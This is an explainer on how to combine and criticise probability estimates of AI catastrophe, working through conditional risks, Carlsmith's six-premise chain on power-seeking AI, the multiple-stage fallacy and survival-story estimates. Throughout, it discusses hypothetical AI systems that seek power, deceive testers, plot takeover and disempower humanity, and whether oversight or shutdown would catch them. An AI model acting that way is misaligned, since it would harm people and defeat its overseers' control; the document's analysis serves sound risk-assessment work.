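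Comparing the first two estimates shows roughly how likely a slowdown must be for both to be right. If the risk is 20% without a slowdown and 10% overall, the chance that developers don't slow down is at most one half. This bound shouldn't carry much weight, because Christiano offered the 10% only as an order of magnitude.

Combining estimates with different deadlines can produce an impossible conditional probability, as a third figure from the same week shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance that things end disastrously "if we press ahead as fast as we can". Dividing that 50% by the one-in-three chance of superintelligence would give a conditional risk of 150%. The division is invalid because the periods differ. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*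 (2026) gives the period for the near-50% figure as three years, while the one-in-three chance covers only one.

### When new evidence changes the odds

Evidence about a trend can arrive quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes going in three months from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. How much should such evidence change an estimate of the overall risk?

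Suppose it makes the forecaster raise P(X) from 0.30 to 0.60. The simplest approach is to put the new probability into the old formula and leave both conditional risks alone:

new P(Y) = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26.

This applies Jeffrey's rule to evidence about X. Doubling the chance of continued growth raises her overall risk estimate from 15.5% to 26%. Each extra percentage point of P(X) adds 0.35 percentage points of risk, because her two conditional estimates differ by 35 percentage points.

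The calculation depends on rigidity, the condition that P(Y|X) stays the same when new evidence changes P(X). P(Y|not X) must also stay the same. If the same news lowered her P(Y|X) to 0.25, her estimate of the overall risk would be 0.15 + 0.02, or only 17%. If it lowered P(Y|X) below 0.225, her estimate of the overall risk should fall, even though continued growth had become twice as likely.

Rigidity is reasonable when the evidence bears on catastrophe only through the trend. News that chip factories are ahead of schedule might be like that, but news about oversight isn't, because weak oversight in the earlier example made growth both more likely and more dangerous. If the forecaster learned for certain that oversight was weak, P(X) would rise to 0.50 and P(Y|X) to 0.46, making the overall risk 0.23 + 0.025, or 25.5%. Jeffrey's rule with her old conditional risks would give 22.5%.

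Evidence of faster progress can break rigidity by moving P(Y|X) in either direction. Growiec and Prettner argue that short timelines and competition between companies leave very little time for alignment research, so learning that progress is fast should raise the risk given that progress continues. Sienicki and Sienicki write that safeguards may fall behind if important new capabilities arrive faster than people can assess each one and respond. They add that existing restrictions might already cover the new capabilities, and that AI which speeds up research could also improve evaluations and defences. Christiano's account of the best available plan depends on this last effect, since the hope is that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Whether they would do so in time is one of the main uncertainties in P(Y|X), so a forecaster who learns that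 progress is faster than expected shouldn't assume that her old figure still applies.

A long trend without disaster should lower P(Y|X), but how much depends on when she expected the disaster. Suppose there has been no catastrophe by the end of 2029, and that she expected 30 of the 120 catastrophes in her 300 growth futures to have happened by then. Removing those 30 futures leaves 90 catastrophes in 270, so P(Y|X) falls from 40% to 33%. If the trend's continuation has also raised P(X) to 0.60, and her risk without growth is still 0.05, her overall risk is 22%. Under rigidity, which keeps P(Y|X) at 40%, it would be 26%.

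If she had expected only 3 of the 120 catastrophes by then, her conditional risk would fall only from 40% to 39.4%. Many pessimists expect AI to become dangerous only once it is powerful enough to win, so the quiet years are roughly what both they and the optimists predicted. The same reasoning applies to how much it matters that current AIs seem fairly nice, a question raised in the Erdil and Kokotajlo interview. Good behaviour is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe AI would probably have behaved worse by now. A pessimist who uses this defence should say which capabilities would be enough for AI to win, because otherwise no amount of good behaviour could count against the claim.

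A safety measure can raise the conditional risk of permanent ruin while lowering the overall risk. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a measure can prevent mostly the catastrophes from which people would have recovered. Suppose 100 of 1,000 futures contain a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and 40 of those lead to permanent ruin. A measure that prevents 50 of the 60 recoverable catastrophes and 10 of the 40 permanent ones leaves 40 catastrophes, 30 of them permanent. The risk of permanent ruin given a catastrophe rises from 40% to 75%, while the overall risk of permanent ruin falls from 4% to 3%.

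### Allowing for a flawed argument

The forecaster's 0.40 is her own opinion, with all her doubts included. What an author publishes is often the number that an argument yields, which is a different thing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. That figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Writing A for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is

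P(Y) = P(A) × P(Y|A) + P(not A) × P(Y|not A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think a flaw rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and a retraction requires a serious and noticeable error.

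They focus on tiny probabilities, where a small chance of error can swamp the calculated figure, but they note that the effect is symmetric. Doubt about an argument pulls very high estimates down, just as it pulls very low ones up. Suppose an argument yields a 0.9 risk of catastrophe if growth continues. The forecaster thinks it is 50% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 0.1 if it isn't. She should then say

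P(Y|X) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Strictly, the 50% should be her confidence in the argument assuming that growth continues, because continued growth might be evidence for or against the argument's assumptions. With her usual 0.30 for X and 0.05 for the risk without growth, her overall risk would be 0.15 + 0.035, or 18.5%. She could consistently present an argument for 90%, believe 50%, and have a p(doom) of 18.5%, but a reader who saw only the 90% would be badly misled.

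The 0.1 is easy to forget, but refuting an argument for catastrophe leaves the reader with whatever risk seemed reasonable without it, which needn't be zero. The limits from the start of the section apply too, with A in place of X. An argument that yields 0.9 and has a 50% chance of being sound is consistent with any conditional risk from 0.45 to 0.95, depending on the estimate if the argument fails.

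Ord and colleagues suggest dividing doubts about an argument into three questions: whether its background theory is adequate, whether its model is adequate given the theory, and whether its calculations are correct. Calculation errors are common in science, but most arguments for AI catastrophe involve very little calculation. Doubts about these arguments mainly concern theory, such as whether training tends to produce AIs with goals of their own, and can easily be large enough to matter.

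A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments, each with an even chance of being sound, would both fail only a quarter of the time. If the risk is 0.9 when at least one is sound and 0.1 otherwise, adding the second argument raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.70. However, published arguments about AI takeover often share premises, and if a shared premise is false, all the arguments that depend on it fail. Readers can also discount twice for the same mistakes. If an author's estimate of 0.40 already allows for mistakes in the argument, a reader shouldn't halve it to account for them again.

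### What a critic may infer

Subtracting the overall risk from the conditional one gives an exact formula for the gap between them:

P(Y|X) − P(Y) = P(not X) × [P(Y|X) − P(Y|not X)].

For the forecaster, this is 0.70 × 0.35, or 24.5 points. A large gap requires both a real chance that the condition fails and a big difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. The gap can't exceed the probability that the condition fails. If someone is 95% sure that the trend will continue, her two estimates can differ by at most five points, so doubts about the trend can't explain why her conditional risk is 60% and her overall risk is 20%.

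A critic who knows only one of the two estimates can infer almost nothing about the other. A p(doom) of 1% is consistent with near-certainty that continued growth would be fatal, so quoting the 1% doesn't answer a warning about continued growth. With both estimates, the critic can calculate the ceiling on P(X) and ask for evidence that X is that unlikely. Someone who must be 97.5% confident that a trend will stop should be able to name what is likely to stop it, such as a shortage of electricity or an international agreement. If she can't, the critic can fairly conclude that her numbers need revising, but not that she is insincere about the 40%.

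We can't infer safety from the end of the trend either. "If growth continues, catastrophe follows; growth will stop; so there will be no catastrophe" is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) explains that the conclusion's probability depends on more than the conditional risk, including on P(Y|not X). The forecaster is 95% confident of avoiding catastrophe if growth falters only because she separately estimated the risk in that case at 0.05. Someone else with the same 0.30 and 0.40 might estimate it at 0.50.

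People seem to find it harder to reason from the condition being false than from it being true. *Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities* reports three experiments in which participants' answers were much closer to the coherent values for modus ponens than for denying the antecedent. An author can spare readers this difficulty by stating the risk if the trend stops. If she gives only P(X), P(Y|X) and P(Y), they can calculate it by subtracting P(X) × P(Y|X) from P(Y) and dividing by P(not X). If the forecaster put P(Y) at 0.30, with her P(X) of 0.30 and P(Y|X) of 0.40, the risk would be about 26% even if growth faltered, and critics should then ask her about that risk.

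## Splitting the argument into premises and multiplying

Many writers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by splitting the route to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones hold, and multiplying. The steps form a premise chain, and multiplying their probabilities is an application of the chain rule. People dispute whether the estimates for the steps are reliable, and some think the method nearly always underestimates the probability of catastrophe.

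### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". All six premises are about what happens by 2070.

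| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the rest follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 21% | 25% |
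| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% | – |

An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

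The last two columns are calculated from Carlsmith's numbers. The final column gives the probability that all the later premises are true, given that the premise in that row and all earlier ones are true. The same person can therefore say 5%, 10% or 25% without changing her mind, depending on how many premises she assumes. Someone who thinks today's AI agents already show that the first two premises are true, and who accepts the other four numbers, should put the risk at about 10%.

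Carlsmith's reasons show how much the estimates depend on the suppositions. The 20% doubt about premise 2 comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do most jobs without any of them planning strategically. For premise 3, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, unless the systems are deceptive. Premise 4 gets 65%, which is high for damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, but this estimate already supposes that builders have strong incentives and that the dangerous systems are easier to make and tempting to use.

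Carlsmith treats these numbers as tentative. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises gives results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations are salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the premises in the report keep their old probabilities. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (0.65 to 0.74, 0.80 to 0.91 and 0.40 to 0.46) is enough to double the product.

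An appendix repeats the exercise with three premises: that people can build APS systems (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%. It should be at least as large as the six-premise product, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to rounding. The agreement isn't strong evidence that the 5% is right, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

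### Why each step has to suppose all the earlier ones

Logicians call the inference from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C" transitivity. It is invalid in all nine of the systems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares. Ernest Adams gave a counterexample in 1965. Suppose that Smith will retire from politics if Brown is elected, and that Brown will be elected if Smith dies before the vote. It doesn't follow that Smith will retire from politics if he dies before the vote.

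This mistake is easier to make in an argument about AI. It doesn't follow from the next two claims that an AI caught plotting to seize power will probably succeed. The first is that if a company catches its AI plotting, the AI is plotting. The second is that if an AI is plotting, it will probably succeed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI plots in 200 of 1,000 futures and succeeds in 160 of those 200, or 80%. Its developers catch it in 20 of the 200, and it succeeds in one of those 20. The two claims have probabilities of 100% and 80%, but the conclusion has a probability of 5%. Plots usually succeed in this example because developers usually miss them, and the conclusion is about the unusual cases where developers catch them.

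The repair is to carry A along. From "if A, B" and "if A *and B*, C" we can infer "if A, C", and seven of the nine systems include this rule, which logicians call cautious transitivity. In probabilities,

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A,B).

The formula is an inequality because C might also happen when A holds and B doesn't. In the example, P(C|A,B) is 5%, which resolves the problem. Carlsmith's premises follow this pattern, with each stated as conditional on all the earlier ones.

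Dropping the suppositions can also make the answer too low. Go back to the forecaster's beliefs about oversight, and suppose she wants the probability that oversight is weak, growth continues and catastrophe follows. Weak oversight has a probability of 0.5. If she then multiplies by her overall probabilities for the other steps, 0.30 for continued growth and 0.40 for catastrophe given growth, she gets 0.06. But growth is more likely under weak oversight (0.5), and catastrophe is more likely when both hold (0.46). The correct product is

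0.5 × 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.115,

which is almost twice as large. Each of the wrong numbers was a perfectly good answer to a different question.

### How doubts add up

Readers often have some idea of how doubtful each premise of an argument is, but no conditional probabilities. They can then use a rule that Adams found. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Adams used this as a test of validity for arguments containing conditionals, and transitivity fails it. In the plotting example, the premises had uncertainties of 0% and 20%, so the conclusion's uncertainty should have been at most 20%, but it was 95%.

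Suppose a valid argument has six premises, each with a probability of 0.95. The uncertainties sum to 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.70. The worst case is that each premise fails in a different 50 of the 1,000 futures. If each 0.95 after the first is instead conditional on the earlier premises being true, the probability that all six are true is exactly 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. This is slightly higher than 0.70 because each later premise fails in 5% of the remaining futures, rather than 5% of the original 1,000.

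Carlsmith's uncertainties for the six premises are 0.35, 0.20, 0.60, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, which sum to 2.15. The rule guarantees nothing once the sum reaches 1. A reader who found none of the premises outlandish, and who checked that the conclusion followed from them, would still have no reason from the rule alone to think catastrophe even slightly probable. Getting to 5% requires the conditional probabilities and the chain rule. For the rule to guarantee that the conclusion of a six-premise argument is more likely than not, the average uncertainty of the premises has to be below about 8%, which is a demanding standard for claims about the next fifty years.

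### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, so the chance of clearing all six was 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

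In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate a general mistake that can make any event look very unlikely. Someone lists stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities together. The mistake has three parts.

*Neglected conditioning.* A forecaster who judges the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which Trump has already won the first four. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates in the spring. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages find it hard, because supposing that something surprising has happened changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

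People tend to choose probabilities near the middle, and those who have read about overconfidence may be especially wary of 90%. But the market's 74% required about 90% for the remaining delegates and 80% for the convention. If an outcome's true probability is 90% and somebody splits it into ten steps, the steps need to average about 99%. A person who never goes above 95% for any step can't get an answer higher than 60% with ten steps. A motivated sceptic can lower the answer further by adding more steps.

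Multiplying the probabilities of the listed stages omits other routes to the event, which can often happen without every stage. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it matters for the forecaster. In one chain to catastrophe, growth continues (0.30), nobody responds effectively (0.50), and catastrophe follows (0.70), for a product of 0.105. Her overall risk is 0.155, so the chain misses about a third of it. The missing 0.05 consists of 0.015 from cases where people respond effectively and catastrophe happens anyway, and 0.035 from cases where it happens even though growth falters.

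Trump's victory is weaker evidence against Silver's forecast than it looks, because 2% events do happen and this is a single case. The comparison between 25% and 74% is more informative because it isolates the later stages, although the market had also seen seven months of news that Silver hadn't. The comparison shows that Silver's probabilities for the later stages needed to rise a lot when the early stages went Trump's way, but it can't show how often staged forecasts go wrong.

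### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's blog post estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), pointing out that the post's probabilities were already conditional, as one of its footnotes explained. Kaufman also saw only one serious route to revival, so the estimate had few alternatives to omit, and denied being a motivated sceptic. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had exceeded a threshold set before the calculation.

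Kaufman conceded more on the difficulty of supposing that surprising things have happened, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated with the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would make it more likely that somebody develops revival technology, and would change most of the other later probabilities too. Nobody can search for such explanations at each of about thirty steps.

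Kaufman defended the method in general by saying that businesses estimate this way all the time. To predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something, they estimate the share who get through each step, which works much better than guessing the total. The comparison supports multiplying the estimates, but a business can measure each step across thousands of visitors, while each of Carlsmith's premises will turn out true or false only once.

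Others have defended the method by pointing out that the chain rule is an identity, so if the product is wrong, either at least one of the factors is wrong or the author wanted the probability of something other than all the steps happening together. That seems right, and it makes "fallacy" an unfortunate name, because it encourages critics to just count the stages in an argument when they need to say which probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing.

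Carlsmith anticipated all three complaints and accepted the third, that some catastrophes would bypass the premises. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. To the other two complaints, Carlsmith replied that a bias in one method doesn't make the alternatives better. Someone who guesses the probability of the conclusion directly can overlook how many separate things have to happen, and some events do require many.

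Better conditioning doesn't always raise the later probabilities. Premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. This suggests that the systems are capable and that earlier precautions failed, both of which make further losses of control more likely. But the damage would also frighten people, and Carlsmith describes how serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even large-scale bans. Anyone who says that 40% is too low for premise 5 because of neglected conditioning has to argue that the evidence of capability and failed precautions outweighs the effect of these responses.

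### Bentham's Bulldog's five ways out

The dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which sets out the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog had considered five ways humanity might escape and judged how likely each was, assuming the previous ones had failed.

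| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default | 70% | 0.30 |
| Researchers make them safe by better methods | 70% | 0.30 |
| People catch them misbehaving and shut them down | 60% | 0.40 |
| They aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.026. Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that the numbers were explicitly conditional and that the case differed from Silver's, where a candidate who had passed the first few stages would very likely pass the rest. Bentham's Bulldog also noted that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

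Harms's best objection is that the same evidence appears at two stages. The third row is conditional on ordinary training having failed, yet the reasons for optimism there include directing an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. If those methods had been enough, the chain would have ended at the second row. Harms suggests merging the two rows into one with a 91% chance of success. The product stays at 2.6%, because 0.30 × 0.30 is 0.09, but few people would have given that 91% figure if asked directly whether researchers will make superintelligence safe in time.

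A commenter on Harms's essay objected that Harms had read the second row too narrowly. Harms had criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, but Bentham's Bulldog had used the term as shorthand for current methods in general. Harms accepted that much of the essay's criticism might therefore not apply. The broader reading makes the 70% in the second row easier to defend, but it makes the double counting worse, because if the second row covers all of today's methods, only new methods can justify the 70% in the third.

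Harms also thinks the list leaves out routes to disaster. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, a single rogue system might do enormous harm while most others behave well, or humans might gradually lose out to AI without any takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it 8%, about three times the 2.6% product of the chain. Quoting the 2.6% as an overall p(doom) would therefore leave out most of the blogger's own estimate.

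The fourth row, the chance of a shutdown, raises a problem with the "if" clause. Harms argues that a worldwide shutdown is what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, so it shouldn't count as evidence against them. On Bentham's Bulldog's numbers, the risk if somebody builds superintelligence is 0.026/0.90, or 2.9%. Without the chance of a shutdown, and with the other numbers unchanged, it would be 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 7.2%. That is close to a no-response risk and is fairer to compare with the book's title. The first row has a similar problem, because its 10% includes a global ban and its only deadline is the very distant future.

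Harms also multiplies stages when it helps. For a shutdown to save humanity, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. At 80% each, the total is 33%, well short of the 60% in the table. A supporter of Bentham's Bulldog could reply that these steps are strongly linked, since people who have just won a fight against an AI would be unusually willing to ban it. To reach 60%, the five steps need to average about 90%.

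Harms gives another example to show that staging can exaggerate danger as easily as hide it. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. If someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival, the chance of extinction over the century is 63%. The commenters replied that catastrophe needs every step to hold, so survival needs only one to fail. That is correct for any given list, but different lists can describe the same outcome, and Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's estimate by starting from survival instead. A person who gets 3% for catastrophe from one list and 37% for survival from another has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%.

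A long chain of premises doesn't have to give a low probability. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, used a list of eleven claims someone might make to reject the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". The list was compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Robins found several of the claims so implausible that the eleven estimates together gave a 37.5% chance of doom. Robins then reduced this to a few per cent for reasons outside the list, including the low estimates of superforecasters.

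A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins updated the eleven numbers, and their product rose to 42.2%. The overall estimate rose from 3.38% (the figure Robins now gives for the earlier version) to 17.42%. Most of the increase came from trusting the superforecasters less and dropping two other adjustments. With the new weights and the old product, the estimate would have been 15.5%. Arguing over how many stages to use can distract from choices like these, which made a far bigger difference.

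### Experiments on splitting and unpacking

Psychologists have tested both worries behind this dispute. In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9⁷). People seem to judge a sequence by how likely each step is, and so overestimate the chance that every step happens. This favours writing out the steps and multiplying.

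Listing alternatives, by contrast, tends to raise estimates. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and usually give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. They asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave "natural causes" an average of 58%. Another group gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so the added detail made this estimate more accurate. But adding detail also raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, much further from the truth.

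People also underestimate what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. When they removed several major branches, the share people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose to only 14%.

These results can push AI estimates in either direction. Bentham's Bulldog's table splits survival into five separate routes, which support theory suggests will make survival look more likely. Describing a dozen ways for AI to take over will make takeover look more likely. Within a premise chain, listing the ways a step could fail may lower the probability people assign to it, and Carlsmith lists three such ways for premise 4.

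Splitting seems to make answers more accurate for some questions but not others. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments in 1994 in which 280 people estimated ten quantities, some directly and some by multiplying parts. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made their answers worse. People are certainly unsure about AI catastrophe, but the experimenters could look up the quantities they asked about, and an error in one part didn't tend to come with errors in the next. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates "all the time". This is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection, and the tournament's questions mostly resolved within a year or so.

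The best reason to split the argument may be that it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith gave numbers mainly for this purpose, and superforecasters have since estimated the probability of the same premises. Two people whose overall estimates are 5% and 50% can find out whether they differ about how hard it is to make AI safe or about how governments would respond, and then discuss that disagreement.

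### Three questions to ask of a chain

1. Is each step necessary? Suppose that one step is false and look for a way to reach the catastrophe anyway. If there is one, the author should estimate it and add it, or call the product a lower bound. Some steps turn out not to be steps at all. The last of the eleven claims that Robins considered is that "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", which is a complaint about the argument and not something that could happen on the way to catastrophe.

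2. Did the author set each number supposing all the earlier steps? It helps to write a sentence or two on how the earlier steps came about before judging the next one, since the explanation often matters more than the bare fact. In the forecaster's case, "growth continued" should bring weak oversight to mind. Evidence that an earlier step has already used up, or ruled out, shouldn't count again.

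3. Does the result survive regrouping? The author can merge neighbouring steps and estimate the combined step afresh, ideally after a few days and without looking at the old numbers. Someone who accepted Bentham's Bulldog's two 70% figures might, when asked the single question of whether researchers will make superintelligence safe by any method, say 75% and not 91%. The product would then be 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 7.2%, nearly three times the original estimate. If the two versions differ by that much, neither deserves a decimal place, and the author should publish both.

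## Estimating from the side of survival

A premise chain lists the steps on the way to catastrophe. An author can also list the ways in which humanity might escape, and estimate how likely it is that all of them fail, as Bentham's Bulldog did with five. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this into a general method. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of these premises to turn out false. They discuss four:

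- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI that took political control but left people free in their personal lives wouldn't count. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban that held for a century and then collapsed wouldn't be enough.

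### Four failures in a row

Write T, C, A and O for the success of the four stories. Destruction requires all of them to fail, so the chain rule gives

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C|not T) × P(not A|not T, not C) × P(not O|not T, not C, not A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The stories can overlap, since governments might ban a technology that nobody could have built anyway. Taking the stories in order avoids counting such futures twice, because the second probability is conditional on the science succeeding.

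They calculate the risk for five imaginary people. The last column below, worked out from their numbers, gives the risk if both plateaus fail.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Overall risk | Risk if AI becomes extremely powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
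| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's and the alignment fan's estimates of overall risk differ by a factor of more than three, but the two nearly agree about how dangerous extremely powerful AI would be. They disagree mostly about whether anyone will build it.

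Some of the paper's figures need correcting. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 6,561 in the probability they give to *destruction*, but both the preprint and the published version say they differ by this factor over survival. The optimist gives survival a 99.99% chance, just under three times the pessimist's 34%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴.

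Their main argument is that a low risk estimate requires a lot of confidence. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk under 5%, you would have to put the risk from such AI below 0.05/0.20, or 25%, and so be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

This is less demanding than it sounds, because the 75% covers two stories together, and 50% for each is enough. Someone who gave all four stories 53% would put the risk just under 5%. The argument is much stronger against people who think the risk is negligible. To get the risk below one in 1,000, they would have to give every story about 82%, each time supposing that the earlier ones have failed.

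Cappelen and colleagues think that assigning 90% to each story is unreasonable, and give reasons for doubting each one. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that their reasons for doubting alignment are weak. Svarc argues that nation-states also have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity, and that an AI can want some power without putting it above everything else. Cappelen and colleagues respond that states deter one another because their strengths are comparable, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence. They add that they meant their arguments only to lower the probability of alignment, not to show that it will fail. The exact number matters, since raising the probability of alignment from 50% to 75% would halve the moderate optimist's risk.

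### When survival needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% had already drawn objections that started from the chance of survival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares put the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of Soares's hope was that AI would take longer than expected. Soares also made quick guesses for the six-premise version, which gave 69%, and took the drop as a sign that they partly reflected the multiple-stage fallacy too.

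Soares suspected that the same pull towards middling probabilities explained Carlsmith's 5%. If each step is assigned about 50%, three steps give one in eight and six give one in 64. Carlsmith had also presented the argument in a positive form, in which humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. Soares argued that this didn't help because it is the same list with each step negated, and it pushes the estimated chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

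Soares wanted a list of conditions that are all necessary for survival, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Soares's illustrative probabilities for these, 50%, 75% and 60%, multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three, since researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of survival, just as Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

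Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related objection by comparing the problem to a board game, in which good players think about which positions would make them confident of winning. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to imagine one particular system and ask whether it would take over. These two approaches can give very different estimates. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of never deploying such a system, the chance that none of them does is 60%. Lifland's own numbers for the six premises gave 30%.

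Carlsmith answered that aiming for a good long-term future brings in too many other issues, including AI misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted this, but thought it was still worth asking which situations would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

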